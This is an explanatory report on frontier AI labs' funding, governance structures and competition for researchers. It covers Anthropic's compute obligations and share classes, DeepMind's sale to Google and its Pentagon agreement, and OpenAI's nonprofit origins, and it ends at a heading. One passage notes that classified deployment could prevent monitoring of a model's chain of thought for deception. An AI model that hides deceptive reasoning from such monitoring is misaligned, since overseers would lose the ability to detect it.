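# How frontier AI labs are funded and structured, and how competition for researchers affects safety and releases

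## What does a frontier AI lab need money and researchers for?

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of a larger company, that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Others include Meta's lab and Elon Musk's xAI. Several of these labs began as small research groups whose founders thought advanced AI could be dangerous and wanted to keep control of it away from ordinary investors. Most later needed more money than donors would give, so they raised it from technology companies and venture capital firms. Anthropic has also raised money on the stock market since November 2026.

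A frontier AI lab's largest cost is compute, the chips and data centres it uses to train and run its models. The lab also needs people who have trained such models before, and they, like compute, are scarce.

### From an idea to a released model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. Work on a new model starts with ideas for improving this process. Researchers try the ideas on small models, where a failed experiment costs little, and keep those whose gains seem to hold as the models grow. They then settle on a plan called the recipe, which covers the size of the model, the mix of data, the order of the training stages and many technical tricks.

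The next step is pre-training, in which thousands of chips process the data for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. The lab corrects this in post-training, using examples of good answers and rewards for completing tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program.

Before release, staff and sometimes outside testers examine what the model can do and how it could cause harm. Most of the leading labs have a safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards must precede the training or release of more capable models. When they release a model, they also publish a system card (some call it a model card) that reports the tests and the known risks. The lab writes both documents and can revise the framework, so much of the framework's effect depends on whether anyone inside the company can insist on following it when a release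 is due. After release, the lab still has to run the model for its customers, and every answer uses chip time.

### What compute costs

Training costs more than serving customers, at least at Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models and $2.4 billion on running models for customers. Kahn (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, citing the company's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) gives a lower figure of $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure expenses in the same period. Even if that total included the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers, the remainder for future models would be more than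 twice as large.

A lab also has to reserve computing capacity long before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. By 10 November 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) put the company's revenue in the latest quarter at $17 billion. Four quarters at that rate would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the year's obligations, which don't include salaries. But revenue had grown by 47% in that quarter.

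Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company will lose customers to competitors if it reserves too little computing capacity, but may not earn enough to pay for it if it reserves too much. He said that it therefore plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Mistakes are expensive because, as Kahn reports, Anthropic's contracts commit it to much of the spending whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

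A charity living on donations could not raise sums like these, and they are large even for investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, less than a sixth of its later total of obligations. Spending this much also ties a lab to its suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing capacity to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these companies could put their own need for chips ahead of Anthropic's. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab face less of this risk, since their parent companies own data centres and can pay for more with money from their other businesses.

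### Why a few people matter

Much of a training recipe is never published in papers. It consists of what people remember about which runs failed, what the warning signs were and what fixed them. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on hiring in China's AI industry, compares this with the early semiconductor business, where companies could not fully describe in patents how they made a good chip. A researcher who changes employer takes this knowledge along, which may save the new employer months of trial and error.

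Few people have had the chance to learn how to lead the largest training runs, because only a handful of companies own enough chips for them, and only a few people at each company direct them. A recruiter quoted in the same report counted about 200 people in all of China who could lead large-scale pre-training. Recruiters benefit when talent seems scarce, so the number deserves some caution, but a personnel manager at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, recalled that the company's list had a few hundred names when it began to hunt for core researchers in 2024. Employers compete for these people because mistakes are expensive. One full experiment with a large model can use computing worth tens of millions of yuan, sometimes more than 100 million (about $14 million), and a wrong choice of method can waste more money than several researchers earn in a year.

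The highest pay offers far exceed ordinary salaries. Meta offered the researcher Andrew Tulloch a package worth up to $1.5 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). That total assumed the highest possible bonuses and a strong Meta share price. Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, turned it down, joined Meta some months later on undisclosed terms, and told colleagues in September 2026 that he was leaving. The package is an extreme case, and nobody is known to have received it. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a commentary on AI pay, argues that employers base such offers on what they would lose if a rival hired the person, so the premium will last only as long as the skill remains a bottleneck and the employer has cash.

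### Legal forms and boards

Who can overrule a lab's managers depends first on its legal form. An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders, who share in its profits and elect its directors. A nonprofit has a charitable purpose and no owners. It can earn money and even own a business, but it cannot pay out profits, so it has no shares to sell to investors. In the United States, state attorneys general oversee charitable assets. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it completed its restructuring in October 2025.

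A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh other considerations against shareholders' returns. It can still pay dividends to shareholders and list on a stock exchange. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

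The duty requires directors to balance these interests but doesn't specify how much weight each deserves. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over the result, so members of the public, whom the purpose is supposed to serve, cannot. A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in 2023 and dropped the status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

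From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI used its own capped-profit structure, which limited investors' returns to a set multiple of their investment and left the rest to the nonprofit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the caps are gone and that all shareholders, including the nonprofit, now hold ordinary shares.

In each of these forms, a board of directors oversees the managers. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that a start-up's board hires and dismisses senior managers, approves budgets, pay and share grants, and advises on large decisions such as a sale of the company. The board does not run the lab from day to day, and it usually learns about a model from the managers it supervises. Its strongest power is to replace the chief executive. Venture capital firms know this, and in return for their money they commonly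 ask for board seats as well as preferred shares, which entitle them to payment before other shareholders. Directors owe their seats to whoever elects or appoints them, so a founder who wants to protect the lab's purpose from investors has to limit investors' voting power over the board.

### Votes without profits, profits without votes

An ordinary share carries two rights. The voting right lets the holder vote on directors and other decisions that need shareholders' consent. The economic right entitles the holder to part of any dividend and part of the price if someone buys the company, and it gives the share its market value. A company can issue classes of shares that carry one right without the other.

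Anthropic has separated voting power from financial stakes in both directions. Amazon's holding included about $32 billion of preferred stock without votes, according to an April 2026 Amazon filing reported by Fortune (2026). Amazon gains if Anthropic grows in value, but these shares give it no say in who sits on the board. In the other direction, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share that has no economic rights but carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the public can buy only Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of those votes. Even someone who bought all the Class A shares would lose a vote on these matters if the founders agreed to vote the other way.

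The same technique can give power to mission guardians, people without a financial stake who can appoint directors or block decisions to protect a company's stated purpose. At Anthropic, these are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who hold another special share, also without economic rights, that lets them elect a majority of the board. OpenAI separated the rights differently. Its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the for-profit company after the 2025 restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft, yet it alone appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

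### How staff turn shares into money

Researchers at a young company receive much of their pay in shares, or in options to buy shares at a fixed price. They earn these gradually, through a process called vesting. In a common arrangement, an employee granted 4,800 shares gets nothing during the first year, 1,200 shares at the end of it, and 100 a month for the next three years. The schedule is meant to discourage employees from leaving early, since those who do give up the remaining shares.

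Vested shares in a private company are still not cash, because there is no public market for them. 宁's commentary distinguishes three prices that news reports often confuse: an employee's monthly salary, the value the next funding round puts on their options, and the amount an outsider actually pays for their shares. The shares become real wealth only when an outsider pays for them. This can happen in a tender offer, where the company arranges for staff to sell some of their shares to investors. The company decides when to hold one and usually limits how much each person can sell. Staff have less protection when a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the business. 宁 warns that ordinary employees' options may be worth nothing in such a deal.

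A stock market listing lets anyone buy the shares, though employees generally have to wait some months before they can sell freely. It also raises money for the company. As of two days before its shares began trading on Nasdaq, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares, and existing holders planned to sell about 24 million of theirs.

Unvested shares give researchers a reason to stay at a lab. But a tender offer or a listing can make them rich enough to leave, whether to start a rival or to stop working, and it also removes one reason to keep quiet about a disagreement.

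### The main labs in December 2026

| Lab | Founded | First funders | Legal form | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Private investors, among them the venture firm Founders Fund | Part of Google, whose parent is Alphabet, an ordinary company | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Meta's AI lab | 2013; reorganised 2025 | Meta itself | Part of Meta, an ordinary company | Meta's shareholders |
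| OpenAI | 2015 | Donors, among them Elon Musk | PBC under the control of a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Private investors, led by the software engineer Jaan Tallinn | PBC, listed on Nasdaq | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; shareholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and private investors | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit company | SpaceX's shareholders |

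For Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and xAI, the directors in the last column oversee a whole group that also has businesses such as advertising or rockets, and no separate body charged with protecting a mission elects them. The labs' legal forms do not show this. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are also for-profit companies, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Trust-appointed directors already form a majority of Anthropic's board, as the company announced when Vas Narasimhan joined it. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust.

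Even a board with undisputed power to dismiss a chief executive cannot make the people who know how to build the lab's models stay. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Much of the evidence on these companies therefore concerns who can stop a lab's leaders and what happens when staff can leave at will.

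## Why did DeepMind sell itself to Google, and did it keep a say over its work?

DeepMind is the oldest of today's leading labs, and its founders spent years trying to keep Google from fully controlling its technology. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Few investors took that goal seriously, but Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, invested early. Other backers included Jaan Tallinn, who later led Anthropic's first funding round, and Elon Musk.

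### The sale and its conditions

By the end of 2013 DeepMind had a program that taught itself to play Atari video games, but it had almost nothing to sell. Google and Facebook could pay researchers far more than DeepMind could, and bigger experiments needed more computing power than a start-up could easily afford. Hassabis also had to keep raising money from investors, which took time away from research. A rich parent company would solve these problems. Hassabis already understood when he sold that the race would be decided by who could afford to stay in it, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's new biography of him.

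Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, after Facebook also pursued it. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, put the price at more than $500 million. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's biography, gives $650 million, of which Hassabis received $136 million. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but the founders turned him down, according to *Book review*, another discussion of the biography on the forum LessWrong.

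The founders asked for non-financial terms as well as money. DeepMind stayed in London, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board to guard against misuse of the technology. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Hassabis as saying that the acquisition agreement also ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes".

Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell what DeepMind could have done if Google broke it. In any case, the founders' position was weak once they had signed, because they worked for Google and Google owned the company through which they would have had to enforce the agreement.

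### One meeting of the safety board

The promised board met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. DeepMind's founders had wanted outsiders who understood advanced AI and worried about it, and Musk was an obvious choice. Four months after the meeting, he and others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit lab founded partly to keep Google from controlling AGI alone.

DeepMind had therefore discussed its hopes and fears with a man who was about to finance a competitor. Google did not call a second meeting. Conflicts of interest like this are hard to avoid, because the outsiders who know enough to judge an AI lab, and care enough to spend time on it, are often people who might fund or start another. A board without such connections would have posed less risk to Google's secrets, but would have relied more on the lab's managers to explain the work.

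### The plan for a separate company

That month, Google announced that it would reorganise under a new holding company, Alphabet, which would own Google and several separate businesses. This gave DeepMind's founders another opportunity. They hoped DeepMind would become one of those businesses, with a board that Alphabet did not control.

Mallaby had unusual access to Hassabis for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his history of DeepMind, so the book is probably stronger on DeepMind's reasons than on Google's. Under one proposal, the new board would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Whenever DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, each would have needed two of the independents for a majority. Alphabet would have paid for a lab but could have been outvoted on the lab's most important decisions, and its directors would have had to justify that to shareholders.

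The founders then made a more ambitious plan, which they called a "global interest company". The term had no legal meaning, but it expressed their view that one corporation should not own a technology that affects the whole world. They presented the plan at a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, so for several years many people at DeepMind expected to leave Google's control.

According to Parmy Olson's May 2021 report in the Wall Street Journal, DeepMind wanted to become a company limited by guarantee, a British form that many charities use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders. They promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails, and they normally take no profits. Alphabet would have kept funding the lab in return for an exclusive licence to its technology, but could not have used that technology for weapons or surveillance. Like a holder of non-voting shares, Alphabet would have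 paid for the research without controlling it.

The founders also looked for outside money, because their threat to leave was only credible if someone else would fund their work. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged to contribute. The talks with Google still went on for years, and in April 2021 DeepMind's leaders told staff that Google had ended them.

### Why the founders could not force a separation

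DeepMind's founders had bargaining power because Google badly wanted their researchers, a group that no other company could easily assemble. If the researchers had all resigned, Google would have lost much of the value of its purchase, though it would have kept the code, the patents and the name. The researchers would have had to give up unvested Google shares, and a new lab would have needed computing power from the first day. DeepMind's British accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and in the same year Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. One investor's pledge could help start a new company, but it could not replace a parent company that absorbed losses of that size every year.

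Google's position also grew stronger over time. Each success, such as AlphaGo's victory over a champion of the board game Go in 2016, made DeepMind more valuable and gave Google more reason to keep it. In 2019 Larry Page, who had backed the purchase, and his co-founder Sergey Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai took over. *Book review* relays Mallaby's view that Page and Brin were by then too inactive to counterbalance Pichai. Turner (2026) recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Pichai refused the separation.

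This experience led Hassabis to focus on building real trust with Google's leaders, so that he would have a say when safety questions came up. He told Mallaby that he had at first wanted "trustless" safeguards, which would work even if the people in charge could not be relied on. He also doubted that a formal board would help much, because he thought it would probably fail to do the right thing in a crisis.

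The board's single meeting in 2015 gives his doubt some support, because the choice of members helped defeat the board's purpose. But Turner points out that an executive with a say in decisions faces the same crisis as a board member and also has shares, friendships with colleagues and a career at stake. Turner also notes that Hassabis came to prefer trust only after Google had refused him the structure he wanted. That does not make the preference wrong, but he did not reach it by seeing an independent board fail, because DeepMind never had one with power over Google.

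### The merger with Google Brain

DeepMind kept some distance from Google for two more years. In a 2023 Verge interview with Hassabis, republished by TechYes, the interviewer describes DeepMind as a separate company inside Alphabet. Google had another AI group, Google Brain, led by the engineer Jeff Dean, and the two groups worked separately.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's leaders feared for the company's search business and declared a "code red". In April 2023 they merged DeepMind with Brain to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive and Dean as Google's chief scientist. Hassabis gained real influence at Google, because he now led far more of its AI work, including the Gemini models that Google would build into its search engine and sell to other companies. In exchange, the lab lost most of what had set it apart from the rest of Google, and by 2026 Hassabis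 himself was calling it the "AI engine room of Google".

The merger also made the old promise about military use harder to apply. In 2014 it was fairly clear which technology DeepMind had developed. But Gemini came from a lab that combined the staff of DeepMind and Google Brain, and Google sold it through a cloud business that already had government customers.

### Google's agreement with the Pentagon

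In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google published its own, broader principles, which ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. That year DeepMind, its founders and Dean also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision.

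In May 2024 about 200 employees, roughly 5% of Google DeepMind's staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", The Next Web reports. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement but later said in an interview that nothing had changed about the principles. Turner argues that the announcement and this claim cannot both be true. He reports that the new test was whether the benefits of a use substantially outweighed the harms. Google can still refuse a contract under that test, but it has to decide case by case, after a customer has already asked.

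In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. OpenAI and xAI reached agreements. Google signed an agreement on 27 April, a source told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). About 600 Google employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse.

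The agreement amended an existing contract, worth $200 million according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026), and extended it to classified networks. It lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. Under the wording quoted in a Verge report republished by TechYes, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has little means of enforcing these limits because it has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Turner also considers the "should not" wording non-binding.

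Google has defended the agreement openly. A spokesperson said the company was proud to be one of several leading AI labs and technology companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that working with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. Hassabis has similarly argued that Google needs to work with governments if democratic values are to prevail. This is a serious argument for supplying a democratic state, but it does not explain why Google accepted limits it could not enforce, although the Pentagon might have rejected anything stricter.

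### Turner's attempt to stop it

Alex Turner was a research scientist on Google DeepMind's safety team. His account is the most detailed record of how someone inside the company tried to use the influence its leaders were supposed to have. But it is only his version, and Hassabis and Dean have not given theirs at similar length.

Turner thought Google would hardly notice if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but might change course to keep a few people it could not replace. He settled on Dean, who co-led the Gemini project and had signed the 2018 pledge. He collected about 250 signatures from colleagues on a petition asking Dean to act. In March he helped persuade Dean to sign an amicus brief (advice to a court from outsiders) supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

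By signing the brief, Google employees made the company look like a less reliable supplier, at least for a few weeks. The New York Times reported that month that their signatures had added to some officials' worry that Google might agree to a deal and later back out, as it had dropped Project Maven in 2018.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, and experts in military and surveillance law reviewed it. The proposal ruled out targeting without human control but allowed uses such as missile defence. Google's chief scientist would have appointed a seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud business that sells to the government. The body could not block a contract, but it could delay one by up to ten days and advise Pichai privately. If he overrode its advice, the override would appear in a yearly report to all AI staff. Google could dissolve the body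 only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. Turner designed it this way because he had seen the 2018 principles quietly disappear.

Turner brought the proposal to a lunch with Dean on 17 March, and Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. Two weeks later Turner sent it directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked it but said an answer would take months. The senior staff had not replied when Google signed. Turner left on 9 June without another job.

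Turner concludes that Hassabis's place among the decision-makers achieved nothing visible. He asks when ethical objections from senior people would ever work if they could not produce one binding clause in this contract. He infers from the result that Dean never threatened to resign, but the inference is weak because Dean could have made the threat privately and failed. Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse. He also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would still have supplied its models. But he argues that Google could then have declined the contract, and that a refusal by a company of its size might have encouraged others.

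Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so its internal process can still stop some projects. Turner replies that such a review works only if Google knows what the customer intends. Google usually will not know this under an agreement that allows all lawful uses on a classified network.

The lab's own framework discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of deception, but the same secrecy could make this safety method harder to use. Google's managers stressed that the Pentagon would get only API access, which normally means the customer's software sends requests to the provider's computers. Turner guesses that Google will instead place servers inside the government's secure network, with no connection back to the company. If he is right, no one at Google could read the reasoning,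 and the military would need its own trained staff to monitor it.

### Hassabis steps back

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would give up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked at the lab for 13 years and had been its chief technology officer, took charge as a senior vice president. He reports to Pichai and oversees research, Gemini's development, and the Gemini app teams. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the lab.

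Google gave its explanation in staff memos by Pichai and Hassabis, published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for the big picture and would keep advising Kavukcuoglu. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) supports part of this account. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that nobody had forced Hassabis out, and that he had been handing work to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year because he preferred science to running a technology business.

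Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the lab was losing some of its independence. The change they described came after Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates and several well-known researchers had left for rivals. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California and said the lab would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

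These accounts are largely compatible. Hassabis may have wanted to go, and Google may also have wanted someone in charge whose main interest was delivering Gemini. The formal change was smaller than the reaction suggests, since Hassabis had already reported to Pichai as the head of a Google unit. But he had chosen to rely on personal influence instead of an independent board, and a successor does not inherit the trust he built with Google's leaders over twelve years. An advisory chair also has less chance to stop a contract or a release than an executive who must carry it out.

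Dean left Google the same day to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, with Google as an investor and cloud provider. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with Dean's pledge but found no public evidence that the Pentagon agreement had caused it.

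*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes Hassabis's 2026 proposal for a standards body within the US government that would oversee all frontier labs. It would be modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. Unlike the boards he once tried to negotiate with Google, it would not need the consent of a lab's owner.

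## Why did OpenAI start as a nonprofit, and why did it take on investors?

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit that nobody could own. They were trying to avoid the position of DeepMind's founders, who sold their company and then spent years trying to limit the buyer's control. Donors funded OpenAI from December 2015, but by mid-2017 its leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted. In March 2019 they announced a company that could take investors' money.

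Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued OpenAI in 2024, and the lawsuit made public an unusual amount of the founders' private correspondence and personal notes from these years, including emails and text messages. Each side has published the passages that support its case, and some of the best-known quotations read differently in context.

### A rival to Google without owners

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. That December the two men announced OpenAI with Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine learning researcher. Musk had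 worked hard to persuade Sutskever to leave Google for OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023).

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) argued that because nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, it was important to have a leading lab that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. A nonprofit would find that easier because it had no duty to earn a return. OpenAI's founding certificate ruled out organising it for anyone's private gain. It also committed OpenAI to seek to open-source its technology "when applicable", which left its leaders some room to decide.

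In November 2015, Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts would mention this rule. Musk replied that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, partly because a nonprofit salary combined with Y Combinator stock would confuse people's incentives. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

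### What donors pledged and what they paid

The announcement said that OpenAI's funders, including Musk, Altman, Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought that figure would make them sound hopeless. In an email that OpenAI (2024) released in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, he proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the others did not provide.

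OpenAI received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, or 13% of the $1 billion announced, according to tax filings that OpenAI (2025) cited in a court motion. OpenAI had said in the announcement that it would spend only a tiny fraction of the commitment in its first few years, so low early payments did not by themselves break a promise.

Musk gave about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent, according to the judge's summary of the evidence in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. In November 2017 he complained that he had supplied 70% of the cash while people named on OpenAI's website had contributed nothing. He gave under a third of the five-year total, so if his complaint was accurate, the other donors gave most of their money later. Brockman had told one prospective donor that he was personally giving $100,000, but he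 acknowledged at the trial that he did not (*Greg Brockman is talking about the earliest days of OpenAI*).

### Recruiting against Google

The founders had to hire from a small group of researchers whom Google could pay more. Around the launch, Altman asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and warned that DeepMind seemed ready to "go to war" over the hires. OpenAI had no shares of its own to give, so it offered shares in other companies. By February 2016 most of the founding team had offers of $275,000 plus Y Combinator stock. Later recruits got $175,000 and a $125,000 bonus that they could take as stock in Y Combinator or in Musk's SpaceX.

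OpenAI could also make promises that a large company found harder to match. It told researchers that it would strongly encourage them to publish, that it would share any patents with the world, and that nobody would profit from their work at the public's expense. Many researchers cared about being able to publish because academic scientists build their reputations on published results.

The founders privately expected the openness to end. In January 2016, Sutskever sent Musk and the other founders an article arguing that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous group that had enough hardware build unsafe AI. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the technology, not that everyone should see the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short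 and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". VentureBeat reports that Musk replied "Yup".

The email shows that less than a month after the announcement, the founders had agreed that the promise of openness was temporary, and the only benefit Sutskever named for keeping it was hiring. This does not prove that they made the promise only to attract staff. The email also weakens Musk's later claim that he gave his money on the condition that OpenAI stay open source.

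The mission attracted a strong team, but OpenAI was still at a disadvantage on pay. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over compensation. Musk himself had hired away Andrej Karpathy, one of its founding researchers, for Tesla. According to OpenAI, he did so after asking the lab to send a team to help with Tesla's self-driving software.

### Why donations stopped being enough

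In 2017 OpenAI was training programs to play the video game Dota 2, and the experiments needed much more compute than the team had expected. Sutskever explained the problem to Musk that June. Until recently, he said, more chips let a lab run more experiments at once but did not make a single big experiment much faster, so a university group with few chips could keep up with Google. New methods allowed hundreds of chips to work together on one experiment, so he estimated that a competitive lab needed at least 10 to 100 times as many chips as before.

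In July he proposed going from 600 graphics processors, the chips used for training, to 5,000. That would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year, which donors could have covered. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that, and thought less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build AGI. He also estimated that Google Brain already had about 100,000 graphics processors.

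By November, Brockman had written in his notes that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, which was more than it received from donors in its first five years. The founders told Musk that they would eventually have to raise $10 billion. He replied that donors who heard that number would "run to the hills". The $10 billion estimate turned out to be low. Anthropic spent almost that much on computing and infrastructure for future models in the first half of 2026 alone.

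Potential funders were more willing to invest in OpenAI than to donate to it. Brockman reported in January 2018 that he had found some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. Fortune (2025) explains that Microsoft and others did not want to donate billions because they wanted a financial return.

### The fight over who would control a company

All four leading founders were open to a for-profit company by the summer of 2017. In July, according to Brockman's messages, Musk said the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. In August, Altman discussed splitting the shares equally among the four, and Musk rejected the idea, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and wanted to be chief executive. In September, he had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation that could become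 OpenAI's new legal home.

Musk said his control would be temporary. Under his plan, he would appoint four directors and the other founders three, so he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, and said he would be comfortable with eventually having a quarter of the influence. But the plan also required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new member, so his four appointees could have blocked every addition and kept his majority for as long as he wanted.

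On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the structure could give him absolute control over AGI. They had started OpenAI partly because they feared that Hassabis might gain such power, and they did not want to create the same risk with Musk. They also questioned Altman's motives and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power over him. They disagreed, because the company would matter more than any individual once it was close to AGI. Both positions are plausible at different stages. A young lab depends on a few researchers, but a lab with billions of dollars of hardware and hundreds of trained staff can survive losing some of its researchers.

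Musk answered within ten minutes that this was "the final straw". He wrote that they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Hoffman then helped cover salaries and running costs.

According to OpenAI, Musk later specified the commitment he wanted. Through Shivon Zilis, a go-between, he asked for two more board seats, a promise that Sutskever and Brockman would not quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit colleagues if they did leave. Sutskever and Brockman never accepted. They worried that Musk could start a competitor while they were tied to a nonprofit that could not raise enough money.

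### Brockman's journal

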